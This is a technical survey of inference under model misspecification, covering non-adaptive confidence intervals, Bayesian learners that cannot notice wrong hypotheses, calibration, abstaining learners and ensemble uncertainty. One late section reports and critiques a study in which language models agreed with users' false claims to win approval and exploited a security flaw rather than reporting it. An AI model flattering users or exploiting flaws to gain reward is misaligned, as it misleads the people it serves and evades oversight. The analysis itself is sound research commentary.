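Analysts would like an *adaptive* interval, one that stays valid when misspecification is large but is short when the truth is simple. Low (1997) proved in *On nonparametric confidence intervals* that no such interval exists when the only assumption is a limit on how sharply the curve can change. As the sample grows, an interval that keeps its coverage cannot shrink at a faster rate than one whose width the analyst chose in advance for the worst case.

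This left open whether the interval could be shorter by a useful constant, say half as wide, and Armstrong and Kolesár showed that it can't. For curves with a limited slope, the best interval of fixed width is 95.6% efficient in large samples when the truth is flat, so no valid alternative could be more than 4.4% shorter on average. In the bump example, the best fixed interval is ±0.34 and the minimum is ±0.33. Their result requires the expanded model to be symmetric, meaning that it allows the mirror image of any curve it allows, and convex, meaning that it allows the average of any two curves it allows.

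If a method seems to do much better, its intervals must therefore miss the true value too often for some of the curves it is supposed to allow. Armstrong and Kolesár simulated samples of 500 observations from smooth curves and applied popular methods that choose their settings from the data. For moderately bent curves, one method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 10.1% of samples in the worst case. A correction for bias raised this to 64.4%. Another method stayed above 90% for these curves but fell to 80.7% for one of the more sharply bent curves, and its intervals were sometimes much longer than the best fixed ones.

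### An interval for each assumption

An analyst can still produce a valid interval by choosing an expanded model and stating M. The next step is to work out the largest bias that the estimate could have anywhere in the expanded model. Armstrong gives the resulting interval as

estimate ± (worst-case bias + 1.96 standard errors)

The analyst can estimate the height at x = 0.5 with a weighted average of nearby observations, using weights that fall linearly to zero at a distance w. The estimate's worst-case bias is Cw/3 and its standard error is √(2/(3000w)). A larger w reduces the standard error but increases the worst-case bias, so the analyst picks the w that makes the interval shortest. This choice depends on C and the number of observations but not on the outcomes.

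The table gives the result for several values of C. The last column is the smallest average half-width any valid method could achieve if the curve is in fact flat.

| Assumed limit on slope, C | Observations used | Worst-case bias | Standard error | Interval | Minimum if flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.03 | ±0.06 | ±0.05 |
| 1 | 359 | 0.06 | 0.06 | ±0.18 | ±0.15 |
| 10 | 77 | 0.13 | 0.13 | ±0.39 | ±0.33 |
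| 100 | 17 | 0.28 | 0.28 | ±0.83 | ±0.71 |

The interval for C = 10 is slightly wider than the ±0.34 of the best fixed interval because the simple formula allows for bias in both directions at once. All the intervals with C above zero narrow slowly with more data, since halving the width takes eight times as many observations.

The expanded model also affects which estimate is best. In Huber's model, where up to a fraction M of the observations can come from any distribution, the mean has infinite worst-case bias, while the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimator. If M is 5% and the good observations are normal, bad ones can move the median by at most 0.066 standard deviations in a large sample.

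For the telephone survey, the expanded model can let the 400 people who did not answer differ from the 600 who did. If all 400 would have said no, the share of yes among the 1,000 people called is 30%, and if all would have said yes, it is 70%. If the analyst assumes that the share among the 400 is within 10 percentage points of the 50% among the 600, the range narrows to 46–54%, before any allowance for sampling error. Calling a million people would reduce the sampling error but, at the same response rate, would not narrow the range. In this case the data don't even provide a lower limit on M.

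Since the data cannot supply M, it is natural to report results for several values. *Higher Order Influence Functions and Minimax Estimation of Nonlinear Functionals* (2016) recommends publishing the interval for each assumed level of smoothness. The paper adds that this is useful only if experts can translate their informal opinions about how wiggly a curve is into the analyst's measure of smoothness, and it leaves open which measure, if any, would let them do so.

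Armstrong and Kolesár made such a judgement in their election study. They considered values of C from 0.0002 to 0.1 and described 0.05 as quite conservative. At that value, using the true curve instead of the straight line could reduce the squared error in predicting the next result after a 20-point win by up to 71.5%. They expected researchers to find such a large improvement implausible. For every C they tried from 0.005 upwards, the estimated advantage was between 5.8 and 7.4 points, so the choice of C affected the width of the interval more than the conclusion that incumbents have an advantage.

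Setting M equal to the lower limit from the data can lead an analyst to report no uncertainty at all. *Nonparametric Regression, Confidence Regions and Regularization* (2007) computes bounds for a curve under a limit K on its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. In one example, the smallest K consistent with the data is about 117, and at that value the upper and lower bounds coincide, leaving a single curve. The bounds separate only for larger values of K, and the data do not determine how much larger K should be.

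Choosing too small an M usually does more damage than leaving the bias out of the formula. Armstrong reports that with local linear regression, a common method, intervals that ignore bias have about 92% coverage rather than 95% if the analyst chose the window well for the correct M. Raising the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.18 restores 95% coverage.

### Good estimates without good error bars

Even where an adaptive interval is impossible, the analyst can often construct an adaptive estimate, which is nearly as accurate over a wide range of values of M as if M were known. One way to do this is Lepski's method, in which the analyst averages the data in a narrow window around the point of interest and widens the window step by step. The analyst stops when the new average differs from an earlier one by more than noise would explain, since this suggests that the wider window has introduced bias.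 Kwon and Kwon (2020) note in *Adaptive Inference in Multivariate Nonparametric Regression Models Under Monotonicity* that not knowing the smoothness generally reduces accuracy by only a logarithmic factor.

In the bump example, if the curve is flat, the window will usually grow to include most of the data, and the error will be around 0.03. If the curve has a bump 0.25 high, the method will often miss it and be wrong by nearly 0.25. That is not much worse than the typical error of the best estimator designed for C = 10, which can be about 0.18 even with the right limit. The adaptive estimate is therefore reasonable in both cases.

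But the analyst usually can't tell which case applies, so an interval has to be wide enough for both. A short interval around the adaptive estimate would be right only if the curve is flat. *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) reports that intervals centred on optimally adaptive estimates generally either have poor coverage or are longer than necessary. A learner can therefore predict about as well as its data allow and still have no reliable way to state how accurate its predictions are.

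### Assumptions that shorten the interval

The impossibility results depend on hard-to-detect curves such as the bump, so an analyst can avoid these results by assuming that such curves do not occur.

One such assumption is *monotonicity*, for instance that the curve never falls as x rises. This rules out the bump, which rises and then falls. Observations to the right of 0.5 are, on average, at least as high as the curve at 0.5, and observations to the left are at most as high, so they provide an upper and a lower limit however steep the curve is. The analyst can compute these limits for, say, ten windows of different widths and keep the tightest, using 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96 to allow for the ten attempts. If the curve is flat and the widest windows hold 500 observations on each side, the interval averages ±0.13 or less. *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions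 under shape constraints* (2013) develops adaptive intervals for monotone and convex curves.

If the assumption is false and the truth is the 0.25 bump, this interval contains the true height less than 1% of the time. Even the best test at the 5% level would detect the bump in only 26% of samples.

Monotonicity in some variables is also a much weaker assumption than monotonicity in all of them. A crop's yield may never fall with more fertiliser, but it can depend on temperature and rainfall in any way. Kwon and Kwon proved that if the curve is monotone in only some variables, then for almost any arrangement of the data, every interval that is valid for all such curves has infinite average length. The analyst still needs a limit on how quickly the outcome can change with the other variables. In their simulation with three variables, 20,000 observations and a flat true curve, assuming monotonicity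 in two variables shortened the interval by 14%, and assuming it in all three by 52%.

*Self-similarity* assumes, roughly, that a curve that is rough at fine scales is also rough at coarser ones, where the data can reveal it. This excludes a curve that is flat except for one narrow bump. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (2012) proves that adaptive bands around a whole curve exist once the analyst excludes functions that are too hard to tell apart from smoother ones, but its construction requires the analyst to know a bound in advance. Armstrong points out that self-similarity conditions introduce new constants, which the data cannot determine either. The analyst must now choose how closely fine-scale roughness has to match coarse-scale roughness, instead of choosing C.

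Another option is to weaken the coverage requirement. *Adaptive Confidence Bands* proposes "surrogate coverage", under which a band can adapt and still support sharp conclusions about the main features of a curve. That may be enough for studying the overall trend, but it is little help to someone who needs the curve's height at x = 0.5 and cannot rule out a narrow bump there.

Researchers estimating a causal effect often assume that the bias from unobserved traits is similar to the bias from observed ones. Armstrong notes that economists have long used this reasoning informally, treating a result as robust if it changes little when they add variables, but that it is tricky to turn into formal conditions. Suppose people who took a training course earn 10% more than those who did not, and the gap falls to 8% after the researcher adjusts for age and education. If unobserved traits such as motivation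 would change the estimate by no more than age and education did, the true effect is at least 6%, leaving sampling error aside. If motivation matters three times as much as age and education together, the effect could be as low as 2%, and the researcher has no data on motivation to check whether it does.

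## Can a Bayesian learner notice that the truth lies outside its hypotheses?

Updating alone cannot show a Bayesian learner that all its hypotheses are wrong, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses it started with. The learner can find this out by comparing its data with simulations from its own model, or by comparing its hypotheses with a broader set. Both methods need something from outside the original model and miss some errors.

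### What updating compares

Suppose a fair coin has landed heads 5,050 times in 10,000 tosses. The earlier learner, which assumes that the coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, is now almost certain of three quarters. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) works through the same kind of example and shows that, as the tosses continue, the learner will forever swing between near-certainty of one hypothesis and near-certainty of the other. It gave the true value, one half, a prior probability of zero, and updating by Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

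The learner can protect itself by adding a broader hypothesis. Suppose it gives a prior probability of 1% to the coin having some other fixed chance of heads, with every value equally likely. After the same 10,000 tosses, it favours this hypothesis over the hypothesis that the chance is three quarters, at odds of about 10⁵⁹⁷ to one. Updating can therefore show that two hypotheses are bad if a third one includes the truth.

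But the broader hypothesis still assumes that the tosses are independent. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the learner becomes certain that the chance of heads is one half and keeps giving even odds on every toss. Adding "none of the above" does not help until someone specifies how probable it makes each possible result. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that for such a learner the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known."

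### Certain of being calibrated

A forecaster is *coherent* if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can sell them a set of bets that is sure to lose. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proved that a coherent forecaster who sees each day's weather before forecasting the next must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run.

The proof starts with any test set of days, such as all days with a forecast of about 30%. The only condition is that the choice of each day uses nothing the forecaster did not know the day before. The error on a test day is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus the forecast. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, this error averages zero whatever happened earlier. Now divide the error on the first test day by 1, on the second by 2, and so on, and add up the results. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4,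 so the variance of the sum is at most

¼ × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + …) = π²/24

This bound holds for any number of days, so the sum converges to a finite value with probability one. That can happen only if the plain average of the errors goes to zero. The forecaster is therefore certain that the share of rainy days will approach the average forecast.

All the probabilities in this proof are the forecaster's own, so the proof holds however bad the forecaster is. In one of Dawid's examples, the forecaster announces each day a median for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver. The forecaster therefore believes that the temperature has a one-half chance of exceeding the median, independent of all earlier days. If it exceeds the median on 80 of the first 100 days, the forecaster had given that outcome a probability of less than one in a billion. Yet the forecaster must still put the chance for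 day 101 at one half. Correcting the forecast in light of this record would be incoherent, because the forecaster already took the record into account when making it.

Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities like diagnostic software, and modify or replace them when they clearly fail. He admitted that this is incoherent and not guaranteed to improve forecasts. A prior that always corrected itself would have avoided this incoherence, but Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that there is none. No forecasting rule can be calibrated in every possible world, because it might rain on exactly those days when the rule gives rain a chance below 50%.

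In a published comment, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but did not find the forecaster's certainty unreasonable, because it concerns the infinitely distant future and no finite run of bad forecasts can contradict it. Kadane also pointed out that a complete prior would have to state in advance how the forecaster would respond to every possible discovery, which no human could do. These arguments defend coherence as an ideal, but a real forecaster has an incomplete prior and only a finite record to judge it by.

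### Certain of success at a task that defeats most learners

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that this certainty amounts to arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). In his main example, a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and must judge whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats some block forever. No finite stretch settles the question, because it could be the start of either a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one.

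A learner might give half its prior to fair coin tossing and spread the other half over a list of all periodic sequences. The first sequence, all zeros, would get nine tenths of that half, the second would get nine tenths of what remains, and so on. After ten zeros, the learner would favour a periodic sequence over a fair coin by more than 900 to one.

Suppose each of the next five bits breaks the pattern that is most probable to the learner at that point. Each break removes at least nine tenths of the weight on periodic sequences, but only half the weight on coin tossing. After five breaks, the learner assigns periodic sequences a probability below one half. If the sequence then repeats all fifteen bits many times, that probability rises above one half again. An opponent could keep reversing the learner's conclusion in this way forever.

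Belot proves that for every prior that stays open to both answers, the sequences that cause endless changes of mind are typical in a topological sense. This means that if two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence, a player who wants the learner to keep changing its mind can always succeed, whatever the other player adds. Yet the learner gives the set of all such sequences a probability of zero. Belot objects that Bayesians may not even admit that they might fail. He does not object to the failures themselves, since non-Bayesian methods also fail at this task. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) makes the same charge about forecasting.

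In one of several replies to Belot, Jessi Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argued in 2018 that Belot's standard of what is typical itself requires extreme opinions. By that standard, the proportion of 1s in a typical sequence never settles down, so a learner who adopted the standard would have to rule out stable frequencies in advance. This is a good reason not to read "typical" as "likely", but it doesn't reduce the Bayesian learner's certainty.

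In a 2016 reply, Adam Elga gives up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose a lamp is off, and a learner thinks there is a 50% chance that it will come on some day but gives each particular day a probability of zero. Each dark day rules out only a possibility with probability zero, so the learner stays at 50% however many dark days pass. If the lamp never comes on, the learner never finds out, and it gave this failure a 50% probability from the start.

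Elga's reply shows that Bayesians can be humble, but it concedes that the charge applies to those who keep countable additivity, as nearly all applied statisticians do. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) contributes to the mathematics of this question. Brian Weatherson argued in 2015 that a Bayesian can be modest only by using imprecise probabilities, such as a range from 20% to 60%. None of these replies gives the learner a way to discover from its posterior that it is failing.

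### When more data make the posterior worse

Under suitable conditions, a misspecified posterior concentrates on the best of the wrong hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that the posterior can fail to concentrate this way even in a simple regression.

A fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, x was drawn at random between −1 and 1, and y was zero plus normal noise. On tails, x and y were both exactly 0. The learner chose among polynomials of degree 0 to 50. The only false assumption, shared by all these models, was that the noise had the same size at every x. The flat line y = 0 was the true average at every x. The simplest model contained this line and had a substantial share of the prior.

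With 100 data points, the posterior fitted curves to the noise and predicted badly. In similar experiments with other inputs, the posterior put most of its weight on larger and larger models as the sample grew. Bayesian inference worked very well when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), even though those points lie exactly on the right line.

The failure occurs because a mixture of hypotheses can fit the data better than any of its members. Each polynomial has the same noise level everywhere, but a mixture of many wiggly curves that all pass close to (0, 0) gives narrow predictions there and wide ones elsewhere, much like the spread of the real data. Because the mixture gives the data a higher probability, Bayes' rule shifts weight to the wiggly curves, even though they are worse at predicting the average of y. In a variant with one large but finite model, the posterior eventually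 recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have if the model had been correct.

Their repair is to weaken the data's influence with a *learning rate* η:

posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the data)^η

Ordinary Bayesian updating uses a learning rate of η = 1, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. The SafeBayes method chooses η by testing how well the learner predicts each observation from the earlier ones. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4, so 100 observations counted as roughly 40. Choosing η by Bayes' rule did not reduce it nearly enough. SafeBayes predicted far better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong, and hardly worse when it was right.

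SafeBayes sets η very small only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, so a small η is also a rough warning that something is wrong. But the method only returns the learner to its best hypothesis, which for the U-shaped curve of the earlier sections is still the flat line at 1/3. Grünwald and van Ommen also caution that whether real data cause the same trouble needs further study. Statisticians have since proposed many related repairs, including other measures of fit and posteriors aimed directly at prediction, and *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites some of them.

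### Checking the model from outside

George Box proposed in 1980 that scientists should build a Bayesian model, test it against the data, and replace it when it fails. Gelman and Shalizi likewise reject the idea that a Bayesian must be certain that some parameter value is the complete truth. Working statisticians do not believe this of their models, so they are free to test the models themselves.

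A common way to do so is a *posterior predictive check*, which has four steps:

1. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Compute some statistic, such as the number of heads, for the simulated data.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or so, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

For the learner who believes that the coin lands heads three quarters of the time, the simulations contain about 7,500 heads, with a standard deviation of 43. The real data contain 5,050, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong even though the learner was almost certain of it.

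The choice of statistic determines which errors the check can find. Suppose it rains every second day for 100 days, but in the model each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of the other days. The simulations and the real data both have about 50 rainy days, so the model passes. If the analyst instead counts how often the weather changes from one day to the next, the simulations have about 50 changes and the real data have 99. Dawid makes a similar point about calibration. The overall frequency of rain is a poor test of this model, and the frequency on days that follow a rainy day is a better one.

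A model will pass checks on some statistics whatever the data are. For example, if the model has an unknown mean and a vague prior, the fitted mean matches the mean of the data, so the simulated means fall above and below the observed mean equally often. A check will also miss faults that leave no trace in the data, as in the telephone survey, and will usually miss faults as slight as the bump in the previous section.

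A program could run these checks automatically, but someone still has to choose the statistics and decide what happens after a failure.

### Learners that can say "I don't know"

In 2008, Li and colleagues introduced *KWIK* ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner must either answer each question accurately or output "I don't know", after which it sees the answer. It may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

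A simple method is to keep a list of all hypotheses that fit the answers so far, and to reply only when they all agree. For example, suppose a lock has 20 two-way switches and opens at exactly one of its 1,048,576 settings. Someone names settings, and the learner has to say whether each one opens the lock. Every "I don't know" eliminates one hypothesis, so the learner may have to say it 1,048,575 times. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) uses this kind of problem to show how demanding it is to avoid all mistakes. A learner allowed to make mistakes would say "closed" every time until it was wrong once.

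The guarantee depends on realizability. If the lock opens at two settings, the learner will find one of them, eliminate every other hypothesis, and declare with certainty that all the other settings are closed, including the second one that opens the lock. It sees answers only after saying "I don't know", so it will never discover the mistake. Even if it saw every answer, it would rule out its last hypothesis only after giving the confident wrong reply.

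István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári developed an *agnostic* version in 2011, in which the truth may lie up to a distance D from the nearest hypothesis. In the simplest case, with numerical predictions and no noise, the learner drops a hypothesis when it misses an observed value by more than D. It answers only if the surviving predictions all lie within 2D of each other, and it gives the midpoint of their range. The hypothesis nearest the truth always survives, so the midpoint is within D of that hypothesis's prediction and within 2D of the truth. If the predictions are further apart, at least one must miss the observed value by more than D, so every "I don't know" still eliminates a hypothesis.

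This restores a guarantee, but with a larger error, and Szita and Szepesvári found that learning can be much slower even for simple problems. The learner also has to know D in advance. D is the same as the misspecification bound M, and if the truth is further away than D, the learner can again be confidently wrong.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) avoids assuming realizability by giving a different kind of guarantee. Its learners may abstain for a penalty, and the guarantee bounds their *regret*, the gap between their total loss, including penalties, and that of the best rule in their class. A learner can have low regret and still be wrong most of the time if every rule available to it is bad.

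### When actions produce the evidence

A learner that acts on its beliefs can produce data that keep confirming them. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium in which the learner takes the actions that are best according to its beliefs, and those beliefs fit the resulting data as well as any hypothesis it can represent. The paper proves that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners with wrong models settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

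In one example, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises them, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so feedback has no effect. The instructor wants a good second performance but dislikes giving undeserved praise or criticism. The best policy is therefore to praise above-average performances and criticise the others.

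The instructor, however, believes that the second performance equals the first plus some effect of the feedback. An unusually good first performance tends to be followed by a worse one, so praise seems to do harm. Suppose an undeserved comment lowers the instructor's utility by 2 for each unit by which the performance was above or below average. In equilibrium, the instructor then criticises every performance below 0.88, about 81% of them. Performance rises by 0.33 on average after criticism and falls by 1.43 after praise. The instructor believes feedback has exactly these effects, so the averages never contradict the belief.

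A plot of the second performance against the first would reveal the mistake at once, because it would show no relationship. The instructor has the data but no hypothesis that gives a reason to plot it this way.

*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent that monitors how well its hypotheses fit. In the example, the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or stay out. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 90% and 40%. The 40% hypothesis is closer to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, so an ordinary Bayesian becomes certain of it and keeps betting on tails. It expects to gain 0.2 a round but loses 0.2 a round on average.

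Lanzani's agent compares the probability that its best hypothesis gives the data with the probability from the best of a much broader set of alternatives. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over rounds and divided by a constant c, is the agent's level of concern, λ. For each hypothesis q, the agent then values an action at

min over p of [average payoff under p + (1/λ) × divergence of p from q]

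and averages the result over its posterior. A higher λ makes departures from q cheaper, so the agent takes worse possibilities more seriously. In the coin example, the average log ratio approaches 0.081. With c = 0.1, λ is 0.81, and the agent values the bet on tails at about −0.19, so it stays out. It would do so for any c below 0.2.

Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, a suitable c keeps the agent's long-run payoff at least close to what it could guarantee itself, even if its model is wrong, and close to the best possible payoff if its model is nearly right. The proof assumes, among other things, that the same hypothesis fits best whatever the agent does. In some decision problems, no rule whose concern for misspecification grows much faster or slower than this one achieves both results. An agent that is too lenient with its model can end up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and one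 that is too demanding plans for the worst case.

An agent that follows Lanzani's rule may also go through cycles. For example, a cautious central bank sees data that fit its model, becomes less concerned, and tries a more aggressive policy. The data then fit the model badly, and the bank returns to caution.

Lanzani's agent notices its ignorance because the broader set of alternatives includes the truth, as the theory assumes. The theory also assumes that outcomes do not depend on earlier outcomes. If the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails and the agent's hypotheses included a 50% chance of heads, its measure of fit would show no problem. Noticing its ignorance also does not ensure that the agent chooses well. It avoids the loss by staying out, but a bet on heads would have earned 0.2 a round.

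### Do language models fall into such traps?

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use Berk–Nash theory to explain why language models flatter users, make up facts and deceive. In their model of flattery, an AI can agree with a user's false claim, which wins approval with probability p_S, or correct it, which wins approval with probability p_H. The AI wrongly assumes that these probabilities add up to one, so it has a single parameter θ for the approval rate of agreeing. If it agrees in a share π of cases, the best-fitting value is

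θ\* = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

Suppose agreeing wins approval 60% of the time and correcting 90%. An AI that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6, infers that correcting would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. According to this theory, correcting is the only behaviour that lasts if it wins approval more than half the time and agreeing wins approval less than half the time. If both win approval more than half the time, either behaviour can persist. If both win approval less than half the time, the AI keeps switching.

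Xu and colleagues tested six language models on claims such as "the earth is flat". The prompt told the models to maximise a user satisfaction score and showed them their last ten choices and scores. The models largely behaved as predicted. Some got stuck agreeing when both choices scored well, and they switched most often when both scored badly.

However, the experiment did not measure whether the models held the one-parameter belief, and the same pattern could have a simpler explanation. Suppose a learner correctly treats the two approval rates as separate, starts with a guess of 50% for each, and always picks the option that looks better. If agreeing is approved 60% of the time, the learner never tries correcting. If both options are approved less than 50% of the time, it keeps switching, because it forgets everything older than ten rounds. This learner has too little data, but its model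 is not misspecified.

A different test could separate the two explanations. A model would be shown 90 cases of agreeing, 54 of which were approved, and 10 cases of correcting, 9 of which were approved. The one-parameter learner estimates θ = 0.55 and agrees with the user. A learner with separate rates estimates 60% approval for agreeing and 90% for correcting, so it corrects the user.

The second experiment, on deception, is even weaker evidence. The models could report a security flaw for a guaranteed 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 points if they weren't caught and losing 100 if they were. Exploiting the flaw has the higher expected score only if the risk of getting caught is below 45%. Models with "overconfident" beliefs exploited it nearly every time, even as the risk approached 100%. But Xu and colleagues had created these beliefs by telling the models in the prompt that the risk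 was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures." The result shows that the models followed instructions. The experiments did not train any models, so they don't show that training produces such beliefs.

Xu and colleagues recommend designing AI systems that cannot represent a low risk of getting caught, which would mean misspecifying them on purpose. In the experiment, models told that the risk was above 90% almost always reported the flaw, even when the real risk was zero. They ignored the evidence as thoroughly as the overconfident models did, and they behaved safely only because the prompt overstated the risk.

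## Why does disagreement within an ensemble miss errors that all members share?

Disagreement measures how members' predictions differ from each other, so an error that all members share cancels out. Suppose five networks value a house at 298, 299, 300, 301 and 302 thousand euros, and it then sells for 350 thousand. The predictions are within a few thousand of each other, but all of them are about 50 thousand too low. The networks would have disagreed by the same amount if the house had sold for 300 thousand. The amount of error that disagreement misses therefore depends on how much error the members share, which in turn depends on how they came to differ.

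### What varies and what stays fixed

A *deep ensemble*, as described in the first section, averages the predictions of networks that share the same data, architecture and regularisation and differ only in their random seeds.

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so other methods get a spread of predictions from a single network. *Monte Carlo dropout* randomly switches off a share of the network's units, say a fifth, at each training step. It keeps doing this during prediction, so running the same input through the network a hundred times gives a hundred slightly different answers. The designer chooses the share, which affects the spread.

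The *Laplace approximation* also starts from one trained network. It measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their trained values, which is the curvature A from the discussion of standard errors. It then draws new weights from a normal distribution that is wide in directions where the fit hardly changes and narrow where it worsens quickly. In variational inference, the simpler distribution that replaces the posterior typically gives each weight its own mean and standard deviation, which training adjusts. Jiménez and colleagues point out that both methods often cover only one of the many solutions that fit the data.

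A *bootstrap ensemble* varies the data by training each member on a random resample of the same data set. But if the data set contains no houses with a sea view, the resamples won't contain any either.

None of these methods varies the hypothesis class or the regularisation, so their members share the approximation error and much of the estimation bias.

### The part that cancels

Write eᵢ for the error of member i, meaning its prediction minus the truth. Suppose that over all the questions the ensemble has to answer, each member's errors average zero and have variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The difference between two predictions is eᵢ − eⱼ, because the truth cancels, and its variance is

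s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

The usual measure of disagreement is the sample variance of the K predictions, which equals half the average squared difference between two members. Hence

expected disagreement = s²(1 − r)

The error of the ensemble's average prediction is the average of the K errors. Its variance is the sum of K variances of s² and K(K − 1) covariances of rs², divided by K²:

error variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/K)

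Adding members reduces only the second term. If s is 1 and r is 0.9, the error estimated from disagreement is √0.1, or about 0.32. The actual typical error of the average is 0.96 with five members and 0.95 with a million.

| Correlation of errors, r | Error suggested by disagreement | Real error, 5 members | Real error, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
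| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Disagreement in a large ensemble is about right when r is 0.5, which is the value a Bayesian learner implicitly assumes. If the members are independent draws from its posterior, the learner treats the truth as one more such draw. Each member's error is then its own deviation from the posterior mean minus the truth's deviation. The truth's deviation is shared by all members and supplies half of each error's variance, so r is 0.5. For a misspecified learner, r is not guaranteed to be 0.5, because the learner could never draw the truth from its posterior.

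Estimating r requires some true answers to compare the predictions with, because adding the same amount to every member's error doesn't change the differences between their predictions.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), on ensembles that forecast El Niño, measures disagreement as a variance of probabilities. It uses an identity in which disagreement on a given input equals the members' average Brier score minus the Brier score of the ensemble. Suppose three members put the chance of rain at 60%, 70% and 80%. If it rains, their squared errors average 0.0967, and the squared error of the average forecast is 0.09. If it stays dry, these become 0.4967 and 0.49. The gap is 0.0067 in both cases, which is the variance of the three forecasts. Disagreement therefore measures how much error averaging removes, but a user needs to know how much remains.

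Shared error matters less when the question is about a difference. *Wrong Together* (2026) studies models that simulate how people in different countries answer surveys. It finds that disagreement is a better warning of errors in the estimated gap between two populations than of errors in the estimate for one population. An error that is the same for both populations cancels out of the gap.

### Bias that passes for noise

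A network that predicts a number often has a second output for the noise. For each input x it gives a prediction f̂(x) and a variance v(x), and a common training loss for an observed outcome y is

(y − f̂)²/(2v) + ½ log v

A larger v makes errors cheaper, and the logarithm stops the network from making v as large as possible. To see what v the network learns, hold x and f̂ fixed and write M for the average of (y − f̂)² at that x. The average loss is M/(2v) + ½ log v. Its derivative with respect to v is

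−M/(2v²) + 1/(2v)

which is zero when v = M. The network therefore learns its own average squared error.

Now let the outcome be the true curve f(x) plus noise that averages zero and has variance σ²(x). Then y − f̂ is the noise plus the gap f − f̂. Squaring this and averaging gives

v(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

because the cross term averages zero. Whatever the network gets systematically wrong at x goes into the output that its users read as aleatoric uncertainty. At the centre of the U-shaped curve from the earlier sections, a flat line with such an output would learn a variance of 0.121, about twelve times the real noise.

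The total variance can still be useful, because at that point a range of two standard deviations around the flat line, from about −0.36 to 1.03, includes practically every outcome. But someone who reads the variance as noise will conclude that no model could do better, even though adding a curved term would reduce the typical error from 0.35 to 0.1.

Jiménez and colleagues note that proposed changes to this kind of training, such as a warm-up phase or a different weighting of the loss, can improve f̂, but that the squared gap stays in v as long as f̂ is wrong. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, acknowledges that an ensemble of overly simple models counts approximation error as noise, but emphasises that this problem vanishes with sufficiently expressive models. Estimation bias remains even with such models.

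### Variation from the seed and from the data

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated both problems on the artificial curve mentioned in the first section:

y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise with standard deviation x²

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve swings up and down more than seven times, with little noise. From x = 0.4 to x = 1, the curve is smooth, but the noise grows to a standard deviation of 1. An ideal estimate would therefore show mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

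One study trained a deep ensemble of 10 networks on one data set. For comparison, it drew 20 fresh data sets from the same process and trained 10 networks with different seeds on each. The spread among the predictions of networks trained on the same data set is variation from the seed, and the spread among the average predictions for different data sets is variation from the data.

The ensemble's members missed the oscillations on the left in much the same way, so they disagreed little, and they predicted noise where there was almost none. With 100 training points, the ensemble's average variance was 0.007, or a standard deviation of about 0.08, while its systematic error averaged 0.147. With 500 points, the variance fell to 0.004, but the systematic error was still 0.100.

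The ensemble also understated the variation that does exist. With 100 points, the average variance in the comparison group was 0.041, about six times the ensemble's. The ensemble's estimates were much closer to the variation due to the seed than to the total, and Jiménez and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles capture only the variation due to the seed. However, the seed accounted for more of the variation than the data did at almost every point, so missing the variation due to the data probably explains only some of the sixfold gap.

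Other methods gave variances that were too high. The Laplace approximation averaged 4.2, a hundred times the average of the comparison group, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the posterior more directly, averaged 2.1. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high variances of such Bayesian methods to their failing to learn the curve from so few points.

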